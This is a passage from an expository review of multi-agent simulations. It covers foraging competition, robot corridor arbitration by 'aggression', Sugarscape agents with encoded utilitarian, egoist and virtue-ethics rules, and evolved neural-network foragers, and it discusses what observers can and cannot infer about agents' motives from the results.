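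Researchers handle the order of agents' moves in different ways. Bennati (2019), in *On the Role of Collective Sensing and Evolution in Group Formation*, has agents act in a random order because food that one agent eats is no longer available to the next. Bahçeci, Katila and Miikkulainen (2023), in *Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search*, record every agent's move and apply all the effects at the end of the step, so the order makes no difference.

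A harsh collision rule can also spread agents out, an effect that *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) examines. For example, two agents might choose independently between a site worth 3 units and a site worth 2. If agents at the same site share its food, each chooses the richer site with probability 0.8 at equilibrium. If they get nothing when they meet, that probability falls to 0.6.

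The average total value of the sites that at least one agent visits then rises from 3.6 to 3.8 units, the most that two agents can achieve if they choose independently and with the same probabilities. The collisions therefore help a designer who wants the sites inspected, but the agents eat only 2.4 units between them, compared with 3.6 under sharing.

### Other agents as a source of information

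Rivals eat food, but their positions can also show where it is. In Bennati's world, an agent senses food only on its own patch, but it can tell which of four directions others are feeding in. "Gregarious" agents head in the most crowded direction, while random walkers ignore the others. A food patch holds about 100 units on average, and agents can share a patch, so they compete only by eating.

Bennati found that gregarious agents ate more than random walkers when few patches held food. The gregarious agents' intake fell as the population grew, because crowds emptied each patch sooner. Their advantage shrank and then disappeared as food became more abundant, because a random walker could quickly find a fresh patch and have it to itself for a while.

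Seeing further made the gregarious agents less successful. Their sensors added up all the agents in each direction, so they could not tell a crowd at one patch from the same number of agents scattered over many. When Bennati started with a population that was 10 per cent gregarious and let agents reproduce with mutations, the descendants of the random walkers evolved to be gregarious too.

These agents approached others only because a feeding neighbour is a sign of food, though an observer might call them sociable. Being in a group did not make feeding more efficient, and each agent got less food when more agents were nearby.

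Bahçeci and colleagues studied eight agents that searched an abstract landscape for high-value points. Each agent could store its finds in a private memory or in a public one that all the agents could read. It could then "exploit" by trying points next to the best one in memory, or "explore" by making a long jump.

The value of a point rose slightly over the first few visits and then fell as more agents came. The researchers tested each strategy against seven opponents that all used the same fixed strategy. They ran each pairing 200 times, for 100 steps per run.

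In the sparse landscape, which had about a million points, exploiting with private memory was best against most opponents. Public memory worked just as well if the opponents never used it, because nobody else was reading it. Exploring was generally better in the dense landscape, which had only 1,024 points, while eight agents taking 100 steps each could make 800 visits.

The best memory to use in the dense landscape depended on the opponents. Private memory was better when opponents exploited points from public memory, because the areas around those points became crowded. Public memory was better when opponents explored from it. These agents searched strings of bits and never blocked one another, so the results apply to a grid world only as far as crowding there has similar effects.

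### One explores and the other stays

Competition can also make two identical agents behave in opposite ways. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (October 2026), Wolfe and Plotkin placed foragers on a line of sites. The foragers start at one end, where there is a reward worth 1 per step. A larger reward, worth R per step, lies d sites away, but they don't know about it. Neither reward runs out.

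At each step, an agent moves to a random neighbouring site with probability ε, its exploration rate. Otherwise it moves towards the best reward it has found, or stays there if it has already reached it. A lone agent usually does best with either ε = 0 or an intermediate value. Because the rate is fixed, an agent that explores enough to find the distant reward also keeps stepping away from it. If the distant reward is too small or too far away, the agent should never explore.

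When two agents are at the same site, they split its reward, so the best rate for one depends on the other's:

- If the rival seldom explores, exploring pays, because the distant reward is uncontested.
- If the rival explores moderately, it finds the distant reward and mostly stays there. It is then better not to explore and to keep the near reward.
- If the rival explores a great deal, it often leaves the distant reward, so exploring pays again.

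For d = 4 and R = 2.1, Wolfe and Plotkin calculated these combined payoffs, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

| What the two agents do | Exploration rates | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 and 0 | 5,000 |
| Both explore | 0.28 and 0.28 | 9,357 |
| One explores and the other stays | 0.3 and 0 | 11,082 |
| Both explore until one finds the distant reward, and the other then stays | 0.36 each, then 0 for the other | 11,362 |

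Two explorers do worse than one explorer and one stayer because they often leave the near reward uncollected and must split the distant reward when both are there. Yet neither explorer gains by changing its rate if the other keeps its rate the same. When pairs of agents adjusted their rates in small steps, 83 per cent of starting points led to both exploring, which yields only 84 per cent of the payoff from one exploring and one staying.

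In this example, both agents would gain from a division of labour, but such cases are rare. In most of the dilemmas that Wolfe and Plotkin found, the agent that had to change its behaviour would lose by doing so, even though the pair as a whole would gain.

In the last row of the table, each agent receives a signal if the other reaches the distant reward, and may then switch to a different exploration rate. The signal does not reveal the reward's size. Signalling raises the combined payoff by 21 per cent compared with both exploring, and the outcome is again an equilibrium. The agent that stays behind does so in its own interest, since it can have the near reward to itself but would have to split the distant one. Signalling cannot help if neither agent ever leaves the near reward, because nothing triggers the signal.

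The model has only two agents on a line, and they never block each other. Wolfe and Plotkin expect similar results in two dimensions but have not confirmed them. Still, in the model, two agents that start out identical can come to look adventurous and timid, because each behaviour is the best response to the other.

### When crowding removes the fitness function

When a whole population competes, it can be hard even to say which policy is best. In *Evolution of innate behavioral strategies through competitive population dynamics*, Liang and Brinkman (2022) simulated agents on a grid where food never runs out but each cell holds only one agent, so agents compete only for space. Each cell has one of five resource levels, and agents reproduce faster on richer cells. Each agent inherits a policy of five numbers, which are the rates at which it tries to leave each kind of cell. From time to time,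 the program removes agents at random until 500 remain.

The 500 agents initially filled 3.1 per cent of a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The policies that spread left the three poorest kinds of cell quickly and stayed on the best kind. They also tended to leave second-best cells, at an average rate of about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers then used smaller grids with the same number of agents. At an initial density of 12 per cent, the average rate of leaving second-best cells fell to about 5. At higher densities, it dropped almost to zero, and the agents stayed in those cells.

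An agent that leaves a second-best cell immediately loses time it could have spent reproducing, and it makes up the loss only if it finds a free best cell. In a crowded world, others take those cells before it can catch up. An observer who knew only the crowded world might conclude that the agents were cautious or easily satisfied, although the researchers had changed only the size of the grid.

The mathematics changes too. At low density, the number of agents with a given policy on cells of level k, written nₖ, changes at the rate

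dnₖ/dt = wₖ Σᵢ (bᵢ + γᵢ)nᵢ − γₖnₖ

Here wₖ is the share of cells at level k, bᵢ is the birth rate on level i, and γᵢ is the rate at which agents leave that level. The first term counts newborn and relocating agents that arrive on level k, and the second counts agents that leave it. Other policies do not appear in the equation, so each policy has its own long-run growth rate (the largest eigenvalue of the system), and the policy with the highest rate wins. The growth rate acts as a fitness function, although the program does not explicitly define one.

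At high density, agents can arrive only on free cells. The first term must then include the fraction of level-k cells still free, which depends on all the agents, whatever their policy. Liang and Brinkman could no longer derive a function that scores a policy on its own. They also showed that the changes in population size do not follow the gradient of any single function, so the population is not simply climbing towards a maximum. At some intermediate densities, many policies coexisted for very long periods.

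If an objective is the quantity that selection raises, the crowded world may not have one, because a policy's success there depends on which other policies are present. In the sparse world, we can tell what selection favours by looking at one policy at a time.

### Robots that get in each other's way

Physical robots face collisions whether or not a designer wants them. Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, calculated how collisions affect foraging. In their simpler scenario, where robots only pick up objects, a larger group collects more in total, but each robot collects less.

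*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* gives a version in which robots also carry the objects home. When two robots come within sensing distance, each stops, turns by a random angle and drives on. The average time for a trip home is

τₕ = τ₀(1 + ατN)

where τ₀ is the time without collisions, α is the rate of meeting another robot on the way home, τ is the time lost in avoiding it, and N is the number of robots. With τ₀ at 16 seconds, α at 0.08 and τ at 3 seconds, a trip takes about 35 seconds in a group of five and 54 seconds in a group of ten. The full model allows for even longer delays, because one avoidance manoeuvre in a crowd often leads to another.

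Simulations with 1 to 10 robots and 20 objects agreed well with the model. Adding robots shortened the job up to a certain group size and lengthened it beyond that, while each robot became less efficient throughout. The position of home also mattered. These robots crowded around a home at the edge of the arena, but when another team put home in the centre, doubling the number of non-communicating robots roughly halved the time.

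In *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021), a model of this general kind also matched experiments with large swarms, but it was less accurate in asymmetrical environments without easily exploited clusters of objects.

### Settling a blocked corridor with "aggression"

Two robots that meet in a corridor too narrow for both have the same problem as two agents at one food cell: one of them has to give way. In 2000, the roboticist Richard Vaughan and colleagues borrowed a solution from animals, which often settle disputes by threatening each other instead of fighting. Zuluaga (2005), in *Rage Amongst the Machines*, describes the procedure:

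1. Each robot sets an aggression level. The higher the level, the closer it lets the other robot come.
2. Both robots back away.
3. When the gap is wide enough for one of them, it drives forward again. The more aggressive robot normally does this first.
4. The other keeps backing away until there is room to pass.

The display interferes with the losing robot, but it is meant to reduce interference overall. Neither robot strikes or disables the other, whereas the reward-trained agents in Gathering can disable a rival with a beam.

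Vaughan's team found that using aggression to decide which robot gave way improved the robots' combined performance. Setting aggression levels by a fixed dominance ranking, or by how much free space a robot could see, worked no better than choosing them at random. Zuluaga, working in Vaughan's laboratory, tried basing aggression on how long a robot had been travelling towards its current goal. If one robot has come 8 metres down a corridor and the other 2 metres, making the first retreat wastes four times as much travel as making the second retreat.

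Zuluaga tested this "investment" rule with six simulated robots that carried goods between two rooms. The second building had longer narrow corridors, and its trials lasted an hour instead of half an hour:

| Rule | Average trips, first building | Average trips, second building |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 28.0 | 25.1 |
| Random aggression | 87.3 | 65.5 |
| Investment | 79.5 | 112.9 |
| Upper limit without interference | 126 | 132 |

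In the first building, random aggression tripled the number of trips, but the comparison was with a poor alternative. Robots without the display had only a slow "panic" routine, which made them wait or wander at random until the way was clear. Investment did slightly worse than random aggression there because the narrow corridor was about halfway between the rooms, so robots often met with nearly equal aggression levels and took longer to settle the dispute. In the second building, the narrow parts were not halfway, and choosing the wrong winner had worse consequences. Investment produced 72 per cent more trips than random aggression there.

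Zuluaga then counted only the time a robot had spent inside the narrow stretch. This version averaged 75 trips in the first building, against 66 for random aggression. In the second, both investment rules achieved about 90 trips, against 64 for random aggression. Part of the improvement came about because robots formed chains travelling in the same direction, without being programmed to, and so met head-on less often.

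In these tests, the random rule scored 66 in the first building, down from 87 in the earlier tests. Zuluaga attributes the drop to a computer with a different operating system and architecture, which altered the simulation's timing. As with the update rule, a technical detail outside the robots' policy greatly affected their performance, so only scores from the same machine can be usefully compared.

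In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell found that fixed dominance is sometimes the better choice when two small robots must share a narrow passage. When the robots met near the middle of a long passage, their investments were nearly equal and the display was slow, so a preset winner saved time. When they met near one end, the display was quick and usually favoured the robot that had travelled further.

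However, deciding in advance which robot wins can shut the other out. In some of Mitra and Shell's simulations, the dominant robot finished more than 15 laps while the other finished none, because the two met every time the lower-ranked robot entered the passage. This is the same as the fixed-order problem, except that the designer's ranking decides the winner instead of the program's list.

In simulations of agents competing for resources, *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games* found that strategies that did worse in direct conflicts could be better for survival when combined with the right foraging settings. An agent's record in fights is therefore a poor guide to how well its policy works as a whole.

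In these robots, "aggression" is a number that determines which robot backs up, and the designer chooses the formula for it that gets the most goods delivered. In *Assault and Batteries*, a talk on robot competition and violence, Vaughan (2009) argued that aggression can be useful in robots, as it is in animals, if "useful" for robots means increasing their value to their owners.

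## Simulations in which moral rules are written into the agents

Researchers have built robots with a number for "aggression", and foraging agents with numbers named after moral ideas, such as selfishness, justice and temperance. Because the researchers wrote these foraging agents' decision rules, we know why each agent moves as it does, and can compare the true explanation with what an observer would have inferred from the results.

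### Bentham's calculus as a move rule

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness for everyone it affects, a view known as utilitarianism. In 1789 he listed seven features that determine how much a pleasure or pain counts, including its intensity, duration and certainty. Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, turned this "hedonic calculus" into a rule for choosing moves in Sugarscape. Their version of the world has a second resource, spice, and its agents can trade, lend, reproduce, catch diseases and kill members of other tribes.

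For each possible move, the program estimates how much happiness the agent and each of its neighbours would gain or lose. It adds up these figures, and the agent makes the move with the highest total. "Happiness" here means sugar and spice. The formula for one affected agent is

h = cp[e(i + d) + γe_f(i_f + d_f)]

Here c is how certain the gain is, p how soon it comes, e how widely it extends, i its intensity and d its duration. The terms marked f are estimates for the future, which γ discounts by half. If e and e_f are both 1, a certain, immediate gain with intensity 3 and duration 1, followed by expected future gains of 2, scores 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

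Kremer-Herman and colleagues describe this as a democratic process in which doomed agents "protest loudly". The protest is a negative number in the total, which larger positive numbers can outweigh.

### Egoists, altruists and adaptive greed

Adding one number, the selfishness factor s, lets the same program produce both egoists and altruists. The program multiplies the agent's own gain by s and everyone else's by 1 − s. An altruist has an s of 0, a utilitarian 0.5 and an egoist 1.

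Suppose an agent has three possible moves, with these consequences:

| Move | Own gain | Neighbours' total gain | Altruist's score | Utilitarian's score | Egoist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the rich cell | 6 | −5 | −5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Take a poorer cell | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Give up food | −4 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −4 |

The altruist gives up food, the utilitarian takes the poorer cell and the egoist takes the rich one. But any agent with s between 0.25 and 0.6 also takes the poorer cell, so we cannot infer an agent's exact selfishness from this choice alone.

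Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2024), in *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, varied s in steps of 0.01 and tested each value on the same 100 random starting worlds (seeds). Purely altruist societies died out in 67 per cent of runs and purely egoist ones in 62 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of societies died out across the range from 0.01 to 0.80, and none did at 0.5. The extinction rate then rose to 21 per cent for values from 0.86 to 0.90 and 56 per cent for values from 0.91 to 0.95.

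The egoists killed and plundered one another. The altruists died out because they gave up moves they needed to survive whenever those moves slightly inconvenienced a neighbour. Giving the agent's own gain a weight of 1 per cent prevented most of these extinctions.

In Kremer-Herman and Jiang (2025), in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, selfishness changes during an agent's life. At the end of each turn, the program works out how many steps the agent could survive on its current stores. If that number has fallen since the previous turn, s rises by 0.01. Otherwise s falls by 0.01. This rule helped altruists and egoists but harmed utilitarians:

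| Starting type | Extinct societies out of 200, fixed selfishness | Extinct societies out of 200, adaptive selfishness |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 83 | 61 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 13 |
| Egoist | 89 | 26 |

The adaptive egoists' average selfishness settled at about 0.52, which Kremer-Herman and Jiang consider close to the utilitarian value. However, their average counts extinct societies as zero, and 26 of the 200 went extinct, so the average among the survivors must have been nearer 0.60. That is still well within the range in which societies with fixed selfishness rarely went extinct.

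### More tribes and more loot

Kremer-Herman and Milkowski (2025), in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, made killing more attractive in these already violent worlds. They wanted to know whether giving every agent a basic income from the environment could replace cooperation.

An agent can attack only a poorer agent from another tribe, and it always wins. It keeps the victim's wealth up to a limit called the combat loot, and the rest disappears. More tribes mean more potential victims, and a higher loot limit makes each killing more profitable.

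Each society started with 250 agents and ran for 5,000 steps. Greedy agents used Sugarscape's default rule, with or without an income of one sugar and one spice per step. Cooperative agents used the utilitarian rule and received no income. The researchers ran every combination on the same 200 seeds and counted the societies that died out:

| Tribes | Loot limit | Greedy | Greedy with income | Cooperative |
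|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

Loot affected extinctions more than the number of tribes did. Among greedy societies with an income, adding a fourth tribe raised extinctions from 4 to 25, while adding one more unit of loot raised them from 4 to 117.

The cooperative agents' success is more likely due to counting their neighbours' gains than to better forecasting. Their formula does estimate future gains, while the default greedy rule is based only on immediate ones. But Kremer-Herman and colleagues had already tested egoists that used the same formula as the utilitarians, and their societies did not fare meaningfully better than those using the default rule.

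Cooperative agents could still kill for the same loot as greedy agents. With four tribes and the lower loot limit, they killed about half as much as greedy agents in the first 25 steps. Killing in the greedy societies had almost stopped by step 500, often because one tribe had exterminated the others. The greedy agents' rule had not changed, but they had run out of targets it allowed them to kill, so an observer who arrived then might mistake them for peaceful agents.

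Kremer-Herman and Milkowski also found that cooperative agents were happier. They measured happiness as a score for family, health, friends, relative wealth and conflict, which is separate from the "happiness" in the move rule. An agent loses points for "remorse" when it kills, so the measure penalises violent societies by design. Remorse does not affect the agent's later choices, because the score plays no part in the move rule. Kremer-Herman and Jiang mention that a user can set the program so that agents gain happiness from killing instead.

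### What an observer can infer from survival

With three tribes and low loot, all 200 cooperative societies survived, as did 196 of the 200 societies of greedy agents with an income. If an observer thinks both kinds of society equally likely and then sees one survive, the probability that its agents are cooperative rises only from 50 per cent to 200/(200 + 196), or 50.5 per cent.

With four tribes and higher loot, only 49 of the greedy societies survived, and the same calculation gives 80 per cent. Survival is better evidence of cooperation in this harsher world because greedy societies seldom survive it. An extinction would be strong evidence of greed in either world, since no cooperative society died out.

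The observer also has to know about the income, which in the mildest setting reduced extinctions among greedy societies from 71 to 4 without any change to the agents' rule. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the societies with the income had learned to cooperate.

A large population would also mislead the observer. With four tribes and low loot, greedy societies with an income had more agents on average than cooperative ones, because free resources made it easier to reproduce.

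Individual choices are more informative when different rules would lead to different choices. For example, a utilitarian agent may leave a rich cell to a starving neighbour, while a greedy agent takes it whether or not it has an income. Even this test separates only broad types, because a wide range of selfishness values can lead to the same choice, as the example of the three moves showed.

### Temperance as four numbers

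Virtue ethics judges people by their character more than by the consequences of each action. *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics* (Lasquety-Reyes, 2019) proposed two ways to put virtues into agents. In the simpler one, a virtue is a single number. An agent with a justice of 75 cheats in about 27 per cent of its trades. Each honest trade raises its justice by 1 and each dishonest one lowers it by 1, in line with Aristotle's view that we become just by acting justly. Agents that start well above 50 therefore tend to become more honest, and those that start well below it less honest.

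Lasquety-Reyes preferred a more complex method because a single number cannot represent inner conflict. He modified Sugarscape to simulate temperance, or moderation in physical pleasures. Each food patch holds one, two or three units. Eating two units is best for an agent's health, while eating three makes it sick. A social rule forbids eating more than one unit, and agents punish any agent they see breaking it.

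An agent goes for the food if four scores add up to more than zero. The physical score is its hunger, and the emotional score is its desire for that amount of food. The cognitive score reflects what it has learned, and the social score reflects past approval or punishment. In one of Lasquety-Reyes's examples, an agent keeps coming across three units:

| Encounter | Physical | Emotional | Cognitive | Social | Total | Result |
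|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Eats and gets sick |
| Second | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | Eats again and gets sick |
| Third | 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | Refuses |

Lasquety-Reyes says that the agent has now learned temperance with respect to three units. The second encounter resembles weakness of will, since the agent eats despite what it has learned. In classical virtue ethics reason is supposed to govern appetite, but here learning is only one of four numbers, and hunger and desire can outweigh it until the agent has had enough bad experiences.

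The agent's character also depended on the size of its world. In a run with five agents on a 5 by 5 grid, one agent gave up eating either two or three units. On a 10 by 10 grid, where agents met less often, another agent ate two units several times before another agent saw it. Its cognitive score was so high by the time the punishments began that it kept eating two units. Lasquety-Reyes leaves open whether this agent is virtuous, since it does what is good for its health but breaks the social rule. He presents these runs as illustrations and follows only one agent in each, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

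The formula also has no term for whether anyone is watching, so an agent that others have punished often enough will refuse two units even when it is alone. This behaviour might suggest that a person had accepted the rule as their own, but the agent refuses because its program counts past punishments.

### A "moral sense" that evolves

*Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies* (Spronck and Berendsen, 2009) supplied the moral categories but let the agents' rules evolve. The world was a 30 by 30 grid that started with 200 agents. Each agent had five to seven rules, such as "if the closest agent is young and I am weak, steal". Children inherited a mixture of their parents' rules, with occasional mutations.

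The researchers gave each of the agents' four actions a moral label in advance. Wandering and foraging were "social investment", stealing was "destructive egoism", and sharing was "true altruism". A society's "common moral sense" was the percentage of its adult agents' actions that fell under each label in the last 5,000 of 20,000 rounds. If 45 per cent of those actions were sharing, the society's moral sense was 45 per cent true altruism.

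Spronck and Berendsen concluded that ethical behaviour evolved under particular settings for family relations and reputation. De Vries and Spronck (2017), in *Evolutionary Cooperation in a Multi-Agent Society*, describe the effect as modest, with agents in some settings stealing very little and sharing in a small percentage of their actions. In the baseline of their own version of the simulation, where agents needed both food and water, agents stole in 46 per cent of their actions and shared in 0.27 per cent.

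The labels do not depend on the circumstances of each action. Foraging counts as social investment even when an agent eats the last food within reach of a starving neighbour, which is exploitation competition. Stealing 25 units counts as destructive egoism whether the victim is rich or about to die. The percentages accurately record what the agents did, but the moral judgement of those actions comes from the researchers' labels.

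### Moral reasoning or a sum

Kremer-Herman and Milkowski write that their cooperative agents "engage in ethical reasoning". One argument for this is that "All decisions and behaviors are ethical, in some way", as Kremer-Herman and colleagues put it. On this view, a computer's decisions are ethical too, and even Sugarscape's default rule is a form of egoism. But if every rule for choosing a move counts as ethical reasoning, the phrase does not distinguish the utilitarian agents from the greedy ones.

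A better argument starts from Bentham, who thought of moral judgement as a kind of calculation. The agents consider everyone nearby, give each the same weight and choose the action with the best total. The objection that they are only adding up numbers would apply equally to a person who followed Bentham's method exactly.

However, the agents can't ask, as a person using the method can, whether happiness is the right thing to add up or whether the total justifies sacrificing someone. They compare amounts of sugar and spice, using a weight that the designer chose. In the adaptive version, the weight changes as the agent's stores rise or fall, but no argument about fairness could change it. Kremer-Herman and Jiang acknowledge that the agents' choices "remain economized", and that altruists, utilitarians and egoists all use the same underlying mechanism.

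Choosing what a utilitarian would choose is also weak evidence of reasoning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly argue that tests that mainly check whether a language model's answers match human judgements may not adequately assess its moral reasoning. With Sugarscape agents, we can read the formula that produces their choices, so we don't have to guess why those choices match a utilitarian's.

The utilitarian agents' goal includes other agents' gains, and they pursue it even when killing becomes more rewarding, so "cooperative" is a fair description of their rule. But the designers did the moral reasoning when they decided whose gains should count and by how much. The Digital Terraria Lab's *Simulations for Artificial Life and Machine Ethics*, the website of the group behind these agents, more cautiously calls its translations of ethical theories "algorithmified approximations".

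## Strategies produced by simulated evolution

In the moral simulations, people wrote either the formula that chose each move or the rules that mutation could rearrange. Other researchers give each agent a small neural network with random connections and let births and deaths determine which networks remain. Nobody writes the resulting strategies, so they seem more likely to be evidence about the agents themselves.

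### How a strategy spreads without a reward

An agent that eats enough copies its network with small random changes, and one that runs out of resources or grows too old dies. That alone can make a better strategy more common. Suppose a mutation makes one agent in 1,000 slightly better at finding food, so that it leaves 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that the others leave. The ratio of mutants to other agents then grows by 10 per cent per generation. It starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 73 generations. The program never scores the two strategies or compares them. (The calculation ignores luck, which often kills a lone mutant before it has any offspring.)

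Many experiments score how well each agent performs. Floreano and Keller (2010) describe the usual method with robots in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. The researcher measures how well each robot performs a task, then recombines and mutates the genomes of the best ones to make the next generation. The designer sets an objective, but the robots receive no reward while they act.

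In one such experiment, robots evolved in fewer than 100 generations to drive round a maze without hitting the walls. The best ones drove at about half their top speed, which an observer might call cautious, and another 100 generations of selection did not make them any faster. When the researchers forced them to go faster, they crashed because their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds and detected the walls too late.

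### Miners and hunters on a million cells

Bejjani and colleagues did not score their agents. Their largest worlds had 1,024 by 1,024 cells and more than 60,000 agents at a time. On a map called Beach, agents need water, which collects in the sea, and "biomass", the material from which they build offspring. Agents leave their biomass where they die.

Agents without a compass sensor sometimes wandered inland, failed to find their way back and died. Their deaths gradually moved biomass from the sea to the land, until too little remained in the water to support the population. In one typical run, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

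With a compass, some agents evolved to walk inland, eat what the dead had left and return to the water. The researchers call this "mining", and count it as having appeared when the biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak:

| Cells per side | Runs with mining, compass | Runs with mining, no compass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
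| 128 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

These agents have no memory, so they cannot be returning to remembered food when they make a mining trip. The compass helped most where a simple rule leads back to water. On an island, for example, an agent can always reach water by walking straight east or west. Mining appeared in all four island runs but in only two of the four runs around a lake.

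In a further 192 runs, populations on the 128-cell map died out at about 25 times the rate of those on the 512-cell map, and mining appeared about six times as fast on the larger map. To test whether a large world behaves like many small ones side by side, the researchers compared four 512-cell worlds with sixty-four 128-cell worlds, keeping the total number of cells and starting agents the same. Mining appeared in all four large worlds but only unreliably in the small ones.

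The proposed explanation is that a large world supports a larger population, which produces more mutations. A locally successful policy also takes longer to spread across the map, so other policies have time to develop. The initial number of agents made little difference, because populations on maps of the same size soon converged.

On another map, Ocean, agents could attack. Those that could see a patch of 7 by 7 cells did much better than blind ones. In the 512-cell world:

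| | With vision | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Average population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Share of actions spent moving | 26% | 42% |
| Share of actions spent eating | 53% | 40% |
| Share of actions spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Kills per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Agents that could see only 3 by 3 cells behaved much like blind ones, and a 9 by 9 view was not clearly better than a 7 by 7 view. Bejjani and colleagues interpret the rare but accurate attacks as predation. However, killing a neighbour both provides food and removes a competitor, and counts of attacks and kills cannot show which benefit selection favoured.

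The attack damage, which the researchers set, also affected how often agents attacked. A normal attack killed its victims at once. When the researchers halved the damage, evolved agents attacked far less often, spent more time foraging and formed larger populations. The weaker attack brought less benefit, so selection favoured it less.

Hunting strategies also depend on the prey. Floreano and Keller describe predator and prey robots that evolved against each other. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predators. The predators first evolved to chase. Later, when the prey raced along the walls, the predators evolved to back against a wall and wait. None of the strategies lasted, because each change on one side favoured a new response on the other.

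### Where eaten food reappears

Polyworld is an older simulation in which agents with evolved networks move over a continuous plane and can overlap, so it has no collision constraint. In *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, Virgil Griffith and Larry Yaeger put a band of food at each end of this world. They wanted to know whether agents would spread out in proportion to the food, as the ideal free distribution predicts. With bands of equal size, the evolved agents came close:

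| Share of food in richer band | Share of agents in richer band |
|---|---|
| 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% |

These percentages leave out agents that were in neither band. The agents had no rule for spreading out and saw only a strip of pixels. Walker points out in *The Evolution of Optimal Foraging Strategies in Populations of Digital Organisms* that animals, too, often match the ideal free distribution without the perfect information that the theory assumes.

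In these runs, new food appeared in the richer band with a fixed probability, regardless of where agents had eaten the last piece. A crowd could therefore deplete the richer band, which made the poorer one more attractive for a while. Griffith and Yaeger then changed the program so that food always reappeared in the band where an agent had eaten it. Almost all the agents crowded into the richer band, because it stayed richer no matter how many of them fed there.

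The researchers changed only the rule for replacing food, but the first population seems to share the food sensibly and the second seems to follow the herd. Selection was partly artificial in both cases. Once the population reached the limit of 300 agents, the program made room for each newborn by killing the agent that scored lowest on a formula the designers had written.

### From frugal to greedy

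When food regrows only where some of it remains, a forager can harm itself by eating too much. Aubert-Kato, Witkowski and Ikegami (2015), in *The Hunger Games*, evolved agents that searched for food patches on a two-dimensional map. The agents' strategies ranged from frugal to greedy, or from "dove" to "hawk" in game-theory terms.

The researchers compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which each player does best by staying put while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. This game arose without being programmed, because moving away from a patch leaves the food to others and also takes the agent off poor ground. An agent that leaves may seem considerate even if it is only looking for a better place to eat.

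Each strategy was stable when its population lived alone. When the researchers made separately evolved groups compete, the same group kept winning. Its agents finely timed their departure from each patch, leaving before they had completely exhausted the food. This restraint preserved the food supply and also helped them beat their rivals.

Reproduction in that experiment depended on a fitness score, and one strategy eventually took over each world. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed the score in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*. Their agents had networks with a memory and lived on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. Agents reproduced if they kept their energy high enough for long enough, and died if it fell too low.

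Two strategies coexisted. Some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate what they met. Others stayed beside a patch, let it spread and ate from it only occasionally. To measure the difference, the researchers took agents from the end of the run and tested them alone, dividing the test into windows of 20 steps:

greediness = windows in which the agent ate / windows in which it could see food

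An agent that saw food in ten windows and ate in four of them has a greediness of 0.4. Of 50 agents tested, 9 were significantly less greedy where food was plentiful than where it was scarce. Hamon and colleagues call these agents "sustainable foragers".

The researchers then let agents reproduce during the test, so that competitors appeared. Average consumption rose significantly, although the group later slowed down again and spread out. A lone forager can leave food and expect to eat it later, but one with neighbours may lose it to them.

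The agents' offspring are born next to their parents and inherit the patch, so restraint may also have spread because it helped relatives. Hamon and colleagues leave this question for later work.

### Altruism measured in costs and benefits

Biologists define helping by its effects on fitness, meaning reproductive success, and not by the helper's motives. Floreano and Keller describe cooperation as help that raises the direct fitness of both the helper and the recipient, and altruism as help that lowers the helper's direct fitness.

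Selection would seem bound to eliminate altruism, but in 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that it can spread when

rb − c > 0

Here c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, or how much more alike their genes are than those of two random members of the population. *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes this rule as a condition on three population statistics. The rule specifies when a trait becomes more common, not what any individual is trying to do.

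Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule with simulated robots. Eight robots pushed eight food items towards a white wall. Each robot's network had 33 connections. Two of its three outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the food it delivered. A robot earned c points for each item it kept. If it shared the item, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split b points.

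The researchers controlled relatedness (r) by cloning. A group of eight identical robots had an r of 1, for example, and a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another had an r of about 0.75. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each combination, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations.

If a kept item is worth 3 points and a shared one 4, the rule gives these predictions:

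| Relatedness | rb − c | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | Sharing disappears |
| 0.75 | 0 | No selection either way |
| 1 | 1 | Sharing spreads |

The results matched the rule in all 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b, and rare whenever r was smaller. When r equaled c/b, the robots shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but the level varied widely between populations.

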